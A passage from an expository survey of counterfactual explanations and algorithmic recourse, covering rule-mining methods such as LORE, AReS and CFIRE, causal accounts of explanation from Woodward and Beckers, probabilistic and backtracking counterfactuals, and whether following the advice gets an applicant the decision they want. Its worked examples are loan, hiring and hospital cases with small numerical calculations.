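| Conditions fit the defendant | Aged 26 to 29, with a record of violent reoffending → high risk | Fewer than five prior offences → lower risk |
| Conditions don't fit the defendant | Six or more prior offences → high risk | Older, with no more prior offences → lower risk |

The rule at the bottom right is the counterfactual one. The rule at the top right shows what counted in the defendant's favour. Its confidence is only about 50%, but its lift is 2.31, so the lower rating was more than twice as common among such cases as among the others nearby. A method that selected only high-confidence rules would have missed it. The rules do not always reproduce the model well, though. Rajapaksha and colleagues scored how well they matched the model's outputs on nearby cases, and the scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and dataset.

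Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, also want to keep rare combinations. Their method builds itemsets level by level, as Apriori does, but with a minimum confidence instead of a minimum support. (They print the formula for lift, but the values they report fit ordinary confidence.) To explain a prediction, the method lists the itemsets that occur in the case and adds up their confidences for each class. In one example, a neural network sorts questions by topic. For "Where is Mile High Stadium?", the word "where" has a confidence of 0.89 for the class of locations, "stadium" has 0.67, and the two together have 1.0, for a total of about 2.56. The only evidence for another class is "mile", which has a confidence of 0.67 for questions about a number.

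The same list can help explain a mistake. The network classified a question about the singer of "When the Moon Comes Over the Mountain" as a question about a mountain, and the itemset that supported this class was the single word "mountain".

Replacing support with confidence has drawbacks. Adding an item to an itemset can never raise its support, but it can raise its confidence. Moradi and Samwald require every part of an itemset to reach the confidence threshold as well, so their method can miss values that matter only in combination. In the table of eight customers, high income and low debt each have a confidence of 60% for approval. With a threshold of 70%, which Moradi and Samwald use in some of their examples, the method would drop both and never consider the pair, even though the model bases approval on that pair. Rare itemsets are also more likely to reach a high confidence by chance.

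### A decision tree in place of the model

LORE uses a decision tree to obtain both a rule and counterfactuals. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, start with copies of the case and repeatedly mix and alter their values. They keep the altered cases most similar to the original, half with the same model output and half with a different one. They then train a small decision tree on these cases to predict the model's outputs.

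In one LORE example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "aged 25 or under, clerk, income of 900 or less → deny". Four other paths lead to "grant", and LORE counts the conditions the clerk fails to meet on each. Two paths require one change, either an income above 900 or a different job. The other two require two changes, including an age above 25, so LORE leaves them out. The result is a range of values that would change the tree's output, which is more general than a single changed input.

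These counterfactuals are true of the tree, but the applicant wants to know about the model. In Guidotti and colleagues' tests on data about income, credit and reoffending, the tree and the model gave the same prediction for about 96% of the cases to be explained. When the researchers changed the cases as the counterfactual rules suggested, the two gave the same prediction only about 59% of the time. With other ways of choosing the tree's training cases, the figure was between 35% and 50%. The tree is least reliable on the far side of the decision boundary, where the counterfactuals are. Running the model on each suggested change before reporting it would catch these errors.

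### Rules that hold for every input

A counterfactual explanation can seem unfair to its recipient. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) gives the example of Bob, who is refused life insurance and learns that he would have been accepted if he didn't smoke. But his friend Charlie smokes and was accepted. A rule such as "everybody who smokes and has a blood pressure of 140 or more will be denied" assures Bob that others like him get the same treatment, though it doesn't tell him what to do.

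The assurance a rule gives depends on where the rule holds. Geng and colleagues distinguish between a rule that holds for every case in a database (data consistency) and one that holds for every possible input to the model (global consistency). The classifier from the first section approves a loan if income − debt + 5 × years in the job is at least 45, with money in thousands of pounds. The applicant has an income of £30,000, a debt of £10,000 and two years in the job. Suppose nobody in the bank's records with an income of £30,000 or less has spent more than four years in the job. The rule "income of £30,000 or less and debt of £10,000 or more → refuse" then holds throughout the records, because no recorded case it covers can score above 30 − 10 + 20 = 40. But the classifier would approve someone with the applicant's income and debt and ten years in the job, who scores 70.

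Checking a rule against every input takes a long time, because all the features that the rule leaves out can vary. For a dataset with 34 features and a rule that fixes 10 of them, a complete check means trying every combination of the other 24. Geng and colleagues avoid this by using a counterfactual search to look for exceptions. For the applicant, it could work like this:

1. Start with no conditions. The search finds that an income of £45,000 leads to approval. To exclude this exception, add the condition "income of £30,000 or less".
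2. Search again among inputs that meet this condition. Five years in the job leads to approval, so add "two years or less in the job".
3. Search among inputs that meet both conditions. Even with no debt, the highest possible score is 30 + 10 = 40, so there are no exceptions left.

The bank can now truthfully say that it refuses everyone with an income of £30,000 or less and two years or less in the job. The rule doesn't include debt, although the debt took ten points off the applicant's score. The procedure works because, as Geng and colleagues prove, every counterfactual for a case must break at least one condition of every globally consistent rule for that case. If a counterfactual met all of a rule's conditions, the rule would predict a refusal for an input that the model approves.

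Geng and colleagues compared their programs with two existing methods. MinSetCover looks for the shortest rule that has no exceptions in the database. Anchors, from the inventors of LIME, adds conditions one at a time and tests each version of the rule on randomly generated cases, until nearly all the cases that meet the conditions get the same output. On a census dataset for predicting income, 97.4% of MinSetCover's rules and about 87% of Anchors' rules had exceptions. In another test, where the model was itself a rule with six conditions that the methods had to recover, the figures were 98.7% for MinSetCover and 92.2% for Anchors.

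Anchors is designed only to find rules that hold with high probability, so a single exception does not mean that it failed. The exceptions can also be unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. But a rule that passes the test may still have an exception that the search missed. On a large dataset of business reviews, with a neural network as the model, between 16% and 23% of the rules from Geng and colleagues' own search-based programs had exceptions.

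### Summaries of a whole model

Developers and regulators often want to know how a model treats groups of people. AReS, which Rawal and Lakkaraju introduced in 2020, summarises the changes that would help each group. It mines frequent itemsets and combines them into rules with two conditions and a change, such as "if sex is male, and if salary is below $50,000, then change salary to above $50,000". It then selects a small set from thousands of such rules.

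Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, criticise AReS for being slow and helping too few people. Apriori works with categories, so AReS has to divide numerical features such as income into ranges, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For a neural network trained on credit data with many numerical features, the rules AReS found in nearly three hours changed the output for 5.4% of the refused applicants. Ley and colleagues' own faster version of AReS reached 52%, so part of the problem lay in the original implementation. Their alternative method reached 93% in under five seconds. It changes the features of every applicant in a group in the same direction, but only by as much as each applicant needs.

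They also asked people with a background in machine learning to judge from the summaries whether a model made it harder for one group than for another to get a better decision. After they excluded participants who had misunderstood the concepts, eight people remained for each method. One model was biased against women in its decisions, but the changes refused men needed had a higher average cost. Most refused women needed a change with a cost of only 1, while most refused men needed one with a cost of 2. Seven of the eight AReS users reported a bias in the changes, but none described it correctly, whereas seven of the eight GLOBE-CE users described it correctly. Ley and colleagues attribute this to GLOBE-CE showing how many people each rule applies to. For a second model, no AReS users and four GLOBE-CE users described the bias correctly. The groups were small, and the researchers were testing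 their own method against a rival, but a plausible cause of the first result is that readers can't tell from a list of rules without numbers what the average person has to do.

Another approach is to summarise explanations of individual predictions. In *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) use a method such as SHAP, LIME or Anchors to find which values mattered for each prediction, and treat those values and the predicted class as one itemset. Their program, CEGA, then runs Apriori on these itemsets and reports rules that start from the class, such as "if approved, then high income". A rule's confidence is the share of the class that has the values in the rule. In the table of eight customers, this rule has a confidence of 100%, since all three approved customers have a high income. The reverse rule, "if high income, then approved", has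 a confidence of only 60%, so an applicant who confused the two would overestimate how much a pay rise would help.

On 20 datasets, CEGA's rules matched the model about as well as those from Anchors, and there were far fewer of them. For the census data, CEGA produced 7 rules and Anchors produced 378. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) got much worse results for CEGA, which usually failed to produce usable rules for every class. The two groups used different kinds of models and mostly different data, so the results don't settle how well CEGA works in general.

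Müller and colleagues attribute part of CEGA's difficulty to the number of frequent itemsets. Every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent, so if a set of 20 features is frequent, more than a million smaller sets are too. CEGA's software therefore limits rules to three conditions, which can make them too general. Müller and colleagues' own method, CFIRE, keeps only closed itemsets, meaning those that would match fewer records if any item were added. In the table of eight customers, {low debt, repaid} is not closed, because all three records that contain it also contain a high income. The larger set {high income, low debt, repaid} matches the same records, so the smaller one is redundant.

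For each class, CFIRE collects the closed sets of features that mattered in many predictions. For each set, it finds the smallest range of values that covers the cases where those features mattered, and splits the range if it includes too many cases from other classes. It then picks a small number of these ranges that together cover the class. Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, and it produced usable rules for every class in all but 13 networks. Anchors, when limited to the same number of rules, failed to do so for 564.

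CFIRE's rules depend on the method used to identify the important features. For one network that predicts whether people will give blood, CFIRE with LIME described likely donors as people who had given blood recently and had given a certain amount overall. With Integrated Gradients, it described them only by the amount. Both sets of rules matched the network about equally well, with scores of 0.899 and 0.895, but they would give a donor different impressions of whether recent donations mattered to the network.

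### Adding causal dependencies

All these methods treat features as if they could change independently, unless someone adds constraints. The counterfactual search that Geng and colleagues use accepts constraints as rules, such as one requiring a person's age to rise by at least four years if their education level rises. CoGS, which Dasgupta and colleagues presented in 2024 to explain rule-based models, goes further by looking for a sequence of changes that leads from the undesired outcome to the desired one and respects causal dependencies between features.

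Such a system assumes that its dependencies are correct, include all the important ones, and apply to the person concerned. Suppose the applicant from the first section can only earn more by changing jobs. Someone who knows this can add the rule "if income rises, years in the job fall to zero", and the program will then suggest an income of £55,000 instead of £45,000.

Association-rule mining would not identify this dependency. The bank's records probably show that people with higher incomes have been in their jobs for longer, because pay tends to rise with experience. A program that treated this association as causal would increase the applicant's time in the job along with their income. It might then suggest an income of £40,000 with three years in the job. The classifier would approve that combination, but an applicant who took a new job at £40,000 would score 30 and be refused.

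## What does a counterfactual explanation establish about the model, and what about the world?

An applicant who reads "if your income had been £45,000, the bank would have approved the loan" can conclude that income was a cause of the model's output, but not that it was the only cause or that a higher income makes people more likely to repay.

Some researchers doubt even the first conclusion. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) compares 25 algorithms and classifies only one as causal, a method that treats each recommended action as an intervention in a structural causal model. The paper argues that the major algorithms rest on spurious correlations because they are not based on a formal theory of causation such as Pearl's. This criticism is fair when the question is why people repay loans, but much less convincing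 when it is why the model returned "refuse".

### Experiments on the model

According to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y (or its probability distribution) while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. The variables can be the inputs and output of a model. The classifier from the first section approves a loan if income − debt + 5 × years in the job is at least 45, with money in thousands of pounds. If we raise the applicant's income from 30 to 45 and leave the debt of 10 and the two years in the job alone, the output changes from "refuse" to "approve". Income therefore caused the classifier to output "refuse" rather than "approve". This can't be a spurious correlation, because nothing else differed between the two runs.

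A single comparison is enough here because a trained model's output depends only on its inputs, unless the model uses random numbers. But the experimenter needs a full list of those inputs. If the bank's system looks up a credit record that doesn't appear on the application form, two identical forms can get different outputs.

Many counterfactual explanations change several features at once. Woodward's test still applies if we treat those features as a single variable whose values are combinations of feature values. The classifier would have approved the applicant if they had earned £35,000 and had no debt, so income and debt together pass the test, and each is part of a cause.

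However, this step should count only the changes that were needed to change the output. Suppose an explanation changes the applicant's income to £45,000 and also changes the postcode, which the classifier ignores. The combination changes the output, so the postcode would count as part of a cause. To avoid this mistake, we can return each changed feature in turn to its original value and run the model again. If the output is still "approve", the change to that feature was unnecessary.

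With this check, every valid counterfactual explanation identifies at least one genuine cause of the output. Basic causal certification is a guarantee that what a method reports about causes is always correct. Complete causal certification also guarantees that the method reports every cause, and the usual methods can't provide it.

### Causes that the explanation leaves out

Because a counterfactual explanation reports only the smallest change that would have altered the decision, it cannot establish all of the decision's causes. The applicant is told about income because changing it was the nearest way to get approved. But time in the job was also a cause, since five years would have led to approval too. Debt was not a cause by itself, but it was part of one cause with income and part of another with time in the job. For example, the classifier would have approved someone with no debt and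 three years in the job.

The list is short for three features, but with 20 there are more than a million groups of features to check, and each group can have a huge number of possible values. A searchable database could spare people from reading the whole list, but someone would still have to compute the list, which may be impractical for a large model.

An incomplete list of counterfactual explanations can hide the cause that matters most to the applicant. Suppose a bank approves anyone who is white or wealthy, and refuses a black applicant who has little money. The bank would have approved the applicant if they had been wealthy, or if they had been white. If the bank's distance measure treats a change of race as very large, its explanations will mention only money. A rule against suggesting changes that nobody can make would have the same effect, even if the bank wasn't trying to hide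 anything.

Testing features one at a time can also fail to find any cause. Suppose that a lender refuses anyone who has an income below £20,000 or has defaulted before, and that an applicant has an income of £15,000 and a past default:

| Income | Past default | Output |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | yes | refuse |
| £20,000 | yes | refuse |
| £15,000 | no | refuse |
| £20,000 | no | approve |

When an application has two features that are each enough for a model to refuse it, the model's output changes only if both features change. A counterfactual explanation that changes both correctly identifies them as parts of a cause, but the applicant can't tell from it that either would have been enough for a refusal.

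*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) proposes a definition of "actual cause" that covers such cases. Roughly, a value is an actual cause if it belongs to a smallest set of actual values that guarantees the outcome, and some alternative value in its place would not have guaranteed it. The past default guarantees a refusal and a clean record would not, so the default is an actual cause. The low income is an actual cause for the same reason.

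In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 would have got the loan even with a much lower income. But an income of 250,000 is enough without any savings and an income of 200,000 is not, so the income of 250,000, rather than 200,000, is an actual cause of the approval. The distinction is useful to someone thinking of changing jobs who wants to know whether they could spend all their savings and still get the loan.

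Even a complete list of the input changes that alter the output can miss a cause. In another of Beckers's examples, a firm hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects every religious candidate, and Cindy rejects every candidate who isn't religious. Nobody gets the job, so changing a candidate's religion never changes the result. Yet Billy rejected the religious candidates because of their religion. If a model contained two parts that worked like this, someone would have to examine its internals to discover that religion was causing rejections, because running it on different inputs would not reveal it.

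### One changed case or a general rule

Identifying a cause may not be enough to explain an output. Woodward also requires an explanation to contain a generalisation relating changes in the cause to changes in the effect. A single counterfactual lacks one, and readers tend to supply their own. Someone who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £50,000 would have been enough too. That assumption is correct for the linear classifier, but a neural network might approve the applicant at £45,000, refuse at £50,000 and approve again at £60,000, and the original counterfactual would still be true.

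The need for a generalisation may also be why the altered images in the second section explain so little. Tiny changes to many pixels changed the label, but a viewer can't tell from them how the classifier would label the next image.

To meet Woodward's requirement, the bank could add a rule: "With a debt of £10,000 and two years in the job, the model approves incomes of £45,000 or more and refuses lower ones." This rule covers both the actual case and the changed one. A rule that described only refusals would not be enough, because it would not specify what happens to everyone else. The most general rule is not always the best. A neural network's complete formula covers every case but is no easier to understand than the network itself.

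These positions are compatible. One extra run of the model can show that income was a cause, but finding out how the output depends on income takes many more runs.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* also supports a causal reading. It considers the view that explaining someone's reasons for a decision means showing why the decision looked good to them. This assumes that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise, which black-box models lack. The paper concludes that the term "causal explanations" better describes what explanation methods produce, and that calling their outputs reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

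### From the forecast to the weather

In a hypothetical example, a program forecasts a storm whenever its only input, a barometer reading, is low. The barometer is always right. Air pressure is low on 20% of days, and storms follow on 80% of those days and on 5% of the others. On one low-pressure day, the program's forecast has this counterfactual explanation: "If the barometer had shown high pressure, the forecast would have been fair weather."

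Someone tests this by pushing the needle up. The forecast changes to fair weather, so the explanation was valid, but the storm is as likely as before because the needle causes the forecast and has no effect on the weather. If someone held the needle at "low" every day, the program would forecast a storm every day, but storms would still occur on only 20% of days (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20).

The program's accuracy doesn't help to settle what causes storms. Prediction and causation can come apart in three ways.

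A model's input and the outcome it predicts can have a common cause. Low air pressure, for example, moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm. In Beckers's version of the loan example, customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box also gets a loan, so a model might learn to predict approval from the box. Taking out a box would then change the model's prediction but not the bank's decision.

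A model's inputs can include effects of what it predicts. A hospital's model might identify patients with diabetes partly from their insulin prescriptions. Deleting a prescription from the record could change the output to "no diabetes", but the patient would still have the disease.

Training can also leave a real cause out of the model. A program that predicts whether a houseplant will survive might be trained on records of watering and soil moisture. If watering helps only by making the soil moist, the watering record adds nothing once the program has the moisture reading, so a training procedure that favours few inputs will leave watering out. No counterfactual explanation of the program's output will mention watering, although the plant would die without it. A cause that never varied in the data is also likely to be missing. If every plant in the records stood by a sunny window, the program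 could not learn that light matters.

Shmueli and colleagues describe the relationships studied in causal inference as causal, and those behind counterfactual explanations as correlations. They also write that a counterfactual explanation describes what causes the model to generate a prediction. Both descriptions of counterfactual explanations can be correct because they concern different systems, the world and the model. The model learned from correlations in data about the world, and those correlations determine how its inputs cause its outputs.

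In their recruitment example, a researcher in causal inference might ask whether race affects the chance of an interview, while a counterfactual explanation might state that the model would have predicted an invitation if the applicant's CV had included Python and AI. The researcher can't observe both outcomes for the same person, so they have to make assumptions about how the data arose, and they report standard errors and robustness tests. Developers of explanation methods take the model as given and judge the results by criteria such as how few changes are suggested and how feasible they are. A method could do well on all these criteria even if none of its suggested changes affected the outcome in the world.

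### What else would have changed?

Even a statement about the model's output can require causal knowledge of the world. "If your income had been higher" might mean that the other features stay the same, or that they change as they normally would with a higher income.

Beckers illustrates the difference with an applicant who has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Under the same rule as before, the applicant falls short by 25,000. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income just above 100,000. But savings here equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit of 2,500. An income of 85,000 would therefore come with savings of 28,000. Since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly the threshold of 225,000, any income above 85,000 is enough.

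Neither figure is reliable without its conditions. An applicant who is told only "just above 85,000" might spend the additional savings and still be rejected. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to list both the variables that have to keep their actual values and those that nobody should interfere with. Savings belong to the second group here, since the applicant has to let them grow as usual.

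Beckers proves that the two readings coincide if no input affects any other. Many methods for advising people assume that inputs don't affect each other, but this is rarely true. The reading that keeps everything else fixed is the usual one in explainable AI. Beckers considers it appropriate for explaining a model, but for guiding action only if the person can keep the other inputs fixed.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

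Often nobody knows exactly what else would have changed. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, therefore attach a probability to each counterfactual. To compare a high income with a low one, for example, their system LEWIS calculates three scores:

- Necessity: among people with a high income whom the model approved, the probability that it would have refused them with a low income.
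- Sufficiency: among people with a low income whom the model refused, the probability that it would have approved them with a high income.
- Necessity and sufficiency: among everyone in the group, the probability that the model would approve them with a high income and refuse them with a low one.

In one example, the model refused Maeve a loan. The sufficiency score for the purpose of her loan was 28%, so she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture. The model approved a loan for Irrfan, and the necessity score for his credit history was 53%, so he would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse history. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, these probabilities reflect uncertainty about what the rest of the input would have been.

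Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants have a high income, independently of everything else that affects the decision. The model approves 70% of the high-income applicants and 20% of the low-income applicants. If a higher income never hurts anyone's chances, 20% of all applicants would be approved with either income, 50% only with a high income, and 30% with neither. The necessity score is then 50/70, or about 71%, the sufficiency score is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the combined score is 50%.

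Without the assumption that a higher income never hurts, the approval rates don't determine necessity and sufficiency, even though income is independent of everything else in this example. The same rates would result in a population where 70% of applicants would be approved only with a high income, 20% only with a low income, and 10% with neither. Necessity would then be 100% and sufficiency 87.5%.

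Galhotra and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If researchers have a causal diagram (a map of which variables influence which) and can estimate the effects of interventions from past data, they can calculate a range for each score. To get an exact value, they must also assume that changing the feature in one direction never makes the outcome worse, and have data on suitable variables to adjust for. They don't need to know the equations that link the variables.

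The diagram makes it possible to study a feature the model doesn't use directly. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online pricing algorithm that set prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Income was not an input, but people with low incomes tended to live further from those stores, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A counterfactual explanation that changed only the algorithm's inputs could not include income. But if the diagram includes an influence of income on where people live, LEWIS can give income a score.

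The scores describe the model's decisions. A high sufficiency score for income means that a higher income would probably have led to approval, but it does not show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Changing the past instead of breaking a law

"If the barometer had shown high pressure" can mean two things. It can mean that someone moved the needle, which breaks the usual connection between the pressure and the reading. The pressure is still low, so a storm is still likely. It can also mean that the barometer showed high pressure because the pressure was high, in which case a storm would have been unlikely. This second meaning is a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps the causal laws intact and supposes that earlier conditions were different.

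De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, build on a formal version of this idea that von Kügelgen and colleagues published in 2023. An interventional counterfactual replaces one function in a structural causal model and keeps the background variables as they were, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the functions and changes the background variables. De Aguas and Jullum object that the unrestricted version lets every background variable change, including irrelevant ones, so they let the user choose which ones may change and call this set the scope.

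Their worked example has three variables, each with its own background influence U:

X = Uₓ, Y = X + Uᵧ, Z = X + Y + U_z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background influences must be 1, 1 and −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

| What may change | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| The function for Y (an intervention) | 1 | 3 |
| Only the background influence on Y | 1 | 3 |
| Only the background influence on X | 2 | 4 |
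| The background influences on X and Y | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Only the background influence on Z | Impossible | Impossible |

If only the influence on X may change, X has to rise to 2, and Z then equals 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If the influences on both X and Y may change, many combinations give Y = 3, and their probabilities depend on how readily we assume each influence varies. If both vary equally, the average answer is X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5. The last row is impossible because Z has no effect on Y.

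De Aguas and Jullum also applied the method to census data. They trained a model to predict, from education, type of employer, working hours and occupation, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They also fitted a causal model of how these features affect one another. They then asked what would have had to differ for people the predictive model placed in the lower income group.

In one version, only the background influence on education could change. Among the alternative circumstances that led to the higher prediction, education was higher 99.6% of the time on average, working hours were longer about 77% of the time, and the occupation was different about 63% of the time. The background influences on hours and occupation stayed fixed, so these two features changed because education did. An ordinary search would treat the three changes as separate.

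The results depend on an assumption about how alternative circumstances relate to the actual ones. When De Aguas and Jullum drew the influence on education independently of its actual value, the prediction changed to the higher group an average of 7.6% of the time. When they kept it close to its actual value, the figure fell to 3.2%. Observational data don't generally determine which assumption is right.

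They also asked how often, among people whose prediction changed from the lower group to the higher one, the alternative circumstances included at least a bachelor's degree. Without any assumption about how actual and alternative circumstances are related, the answer could be anywhere from 0% to 100% in 16 of 18 versions of the analysis. Adding one fact, the share of people whose prediction changed in this way, narrowed the typical range to about 12 percentage points.

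Backtracking suits a person who wants to know how things could have turned out differently. It is a poor guide to action unless the person can change the earlier circumstances. Its answers also depend on the causal model, and De Aguas and Jullum took their model's structure from earlier work instead of establishing it from the data.

### The knowledge behind each claim

The table lists claims that someone might make after the bank's refusal, together with the knowledge needed to support each one.

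| Claim | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| With an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved the loan. | One more run of the model |
| Income was a cause of the model's output. | The same run, with all other inputs fixed |
| No smaller change would have been enough. | A stated distance, and proof that no closer input leads to approval |
| No other input played any part in the output. | The outputs for all relevant combinations of values, and in some cases knowledge of the model's internal workings |
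| The model would also have approved the loan at any higher income. | The outputs for all higher incomes, or a proof from the model's formula |
| The model would have approved the loan if income had risen and the other features had changed as they normally do. | The model, and a causal model of how income affects the other features |
| A higher income would have changed the decision for 62.5% of refused applicants with low incomes. | A causal diagram, suitable data, and the assumption that a higher income never hurts |
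| If income had been higher, the applicant's education would probably have been different too. | A causal model, and assumptions about which earlier circumstances could have differed and how |
| A higher income would have made the applicant more likely to repay. | An experiment on repayment, or data combined with justified causal assumptions |

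## Does following the explanation get the person the result?

A model may still reject a person who makes the change named in a counterfactual explanation, because the change also alters other features or because the model is different by the time the person reapplies. It may also accept a person who is no better qualified than before. Researchers use the word "recourse" for the actions a person can take to get a better decision from a model. An action counts as improvement if it changes the real quality the model is meant to predict, such as the ability to repay a loan, and as gaming if it changes only the prediction.

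### Three kinds of advice

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company whose model selects applicants for software engineering interviews. In the company's past data, suitable applicants often had a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A degree is a cause of being qualified because it teaches skills. GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, since good programmers tend to publish code. An applicant who has neither could study for a degree, or could install a tool that automatically submits changes to GitHub every day.

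The paper compares three ways of choosing what to recommend to an applicant. Let x be the applicant's present features, c the cost of a change, and Xᵖ the features after the applicant takes an action a. L̂ is 1 if the model accepts the applicant, L is 1 if the applicant is actually qualified, and Lᵖ is 1 if the applicant is actually qualified after the action. The advice must have a probability of success of at least t.

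- A counterfactual explanation gives the cheapest changed input that the model accepts: minimise c(x, x′) subject to L̂(x′) = 1.
- Causal recourse gives the cheapest action that will probably lead the model to accept the person: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- Improvement-focused recourse gives the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

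In a counterfactual explanation, the cost is simply the distance between the two inputs.

Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse can recommend different actions when one feature affects another. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual explanation is sure to work only if the changed features have no effect on any others. In their example of a failure, a team wants a better rice harvest and can only choose where to plant. An explanation might recommend a higher field, but if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move could leave the predicted harvest as poor as before. Advice that ignores such effects can also recommend a larger change than necessary, as in the previous section's example, from the same paper, of savings that grow with income.

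Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that people don't change features directly but through actions. "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, working more hours or waiting for a raise. As the first section showed, the bank would refuse the loan applicant again after a move to a new job at £45,000, the income given in the explanation. If the applicant instead stays in the present job and gets a raise of £2,500 each year, the score after two years is 35 − 10 + 20 = 45. The bank then approves the loan at an income of £35,000, which is £10,000 less than the explanation specified.

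Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income and career together. To do this, a program needs information about how one affects the other.

### Accepted but no better qualified

Causal recourse accounts for how features affect each other, but its only goal is still acceptance. If using the GitHub tool takes less effort than earning a degree, both causal recourse and a counterfactual explanation will recommend the tool.

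König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, proposed the third kind of advice to prevent this. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model relies partly on symptoms, so a visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops but would be just as infectious. Getting vaccinated instead would lower the actual risk.

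One experiment compared counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse on simulated people, for whom the result of each action could be calculated. It used four datasets, with ten runs of 200 people on each. Three of the datasets included effects of the quality being predicted, such as symptoms or GitHub activity. On these, the model accepted most people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but almost none of them improved. On the data about programming skill, both methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, whereas improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience. In the fourth dataset every feature was a cause, so nobody could game the model. Even there, causal recourse made only about half of the people qualified, because it looked for the easiest way to reach a score of 50%.

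Improvement-focused recourse doesn't require the model to accept the person, but acceptance usually follows if the model's scores stay accurate. Suppose the advice gives people a probability γ of becoming qualified, the model's average score for them is also γ, and the model accepts scores above s. The people it accepts have scores of at most 1, and the others have scores of at most s. If η is the share it accepts, then γ can't be more than η + (1 − η)s, which means that

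η ≥ (γ − s) / (1 − s).

With γ at 95% and a threshold of 50%, the model accepts at least 90% of those who follow the advice. Lowering γ to 75% reduces that guaranteed minimum to 50%.

The drawback is that a degree takes years, while a GitHub tool takes minutes, so an applicant who needs a job now may sensibly prefer the tool. König and colleagues say that gaming may be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. But gaming tends to stop working once many people do it.

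### When many people follow the advice

Suppose hundreds of refused applicants install the GitHub tool and reapply. The company retrains its model on data that include them, and in these data GitHub activity says much less about skill than it used to. The new model may therefore ignore it and refuse the very people who did what the company recommended. (Models also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the advice, which the next section discusses.)

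In their 2025 paper, König and colleagues define when a method of giving advice is performatively valid. They mix the original data with data on refused applicants who have followed the advice, and consider the most accurate model for the mixture. The method is performatively valid for a group of people if this updated model accepts every input from the group that the original model accepted, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

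Their main theorem assumes that no unobserved variable influences several of the others. Under this assumption, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways:

1. The model's decision, or the choice of advice, depends on effects of the quality that the model predicts.
2. The advice tells people to change such effects.

Advice that avoids both conditions is performatively valid. The proof relies on the fact that retraining gives no reason to treat someone's present features differently if learning what advice they followed would tell us nothing more than those features do about whether they are qualified. Either condition can make the advice informative. For example, an applicant with a busy GitHub page is less likely to be a good programmer if we know that the company told them to make it busy.

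It is less obvious how advice to get a degree could invalidate itself. In the paper's example, half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has an unobserved level of autonomy, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and everyone else who is active on GitHub.

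The applicants the model refuses all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, only those above 0.45 become qualified, about 18% of them (0.10/0.55). Once these new graduates make up a fifth of all applicants with a degree, only about 48% of that whole group is qualified, and the updated model refuses everyone with a degree. A degree does help make people qualified, but the model had used GitHub activity to select who was advised to get one.

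The researchers prove that this can't happen in two types of situation, as long as the advice changes only causes. In the first, the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, so the refusal carries no information about them. In the second, the unobserved influences stay the same, but they combine into a single quantity that can be calculated from the features, before or after the action. This holds, for example, when each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an unobserved influence. The features after the action then give as much information about the unobserved influences as the earlier features did, so knowing about the refusal adds nothing.

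### A worked example of advice that fails

Advice to change an effect can fail even in these two situations. The paper's example is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. Let C be the patient's general score, Y how safe it is for the patient to go out that day, and E the result of a quick examination of the patient's mood. (The paper calls Y the patient's risk, but it treats high values as favourable.) The variables are related as follows:

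C = U_C, Y = C + U_Y, E = Y + U_E

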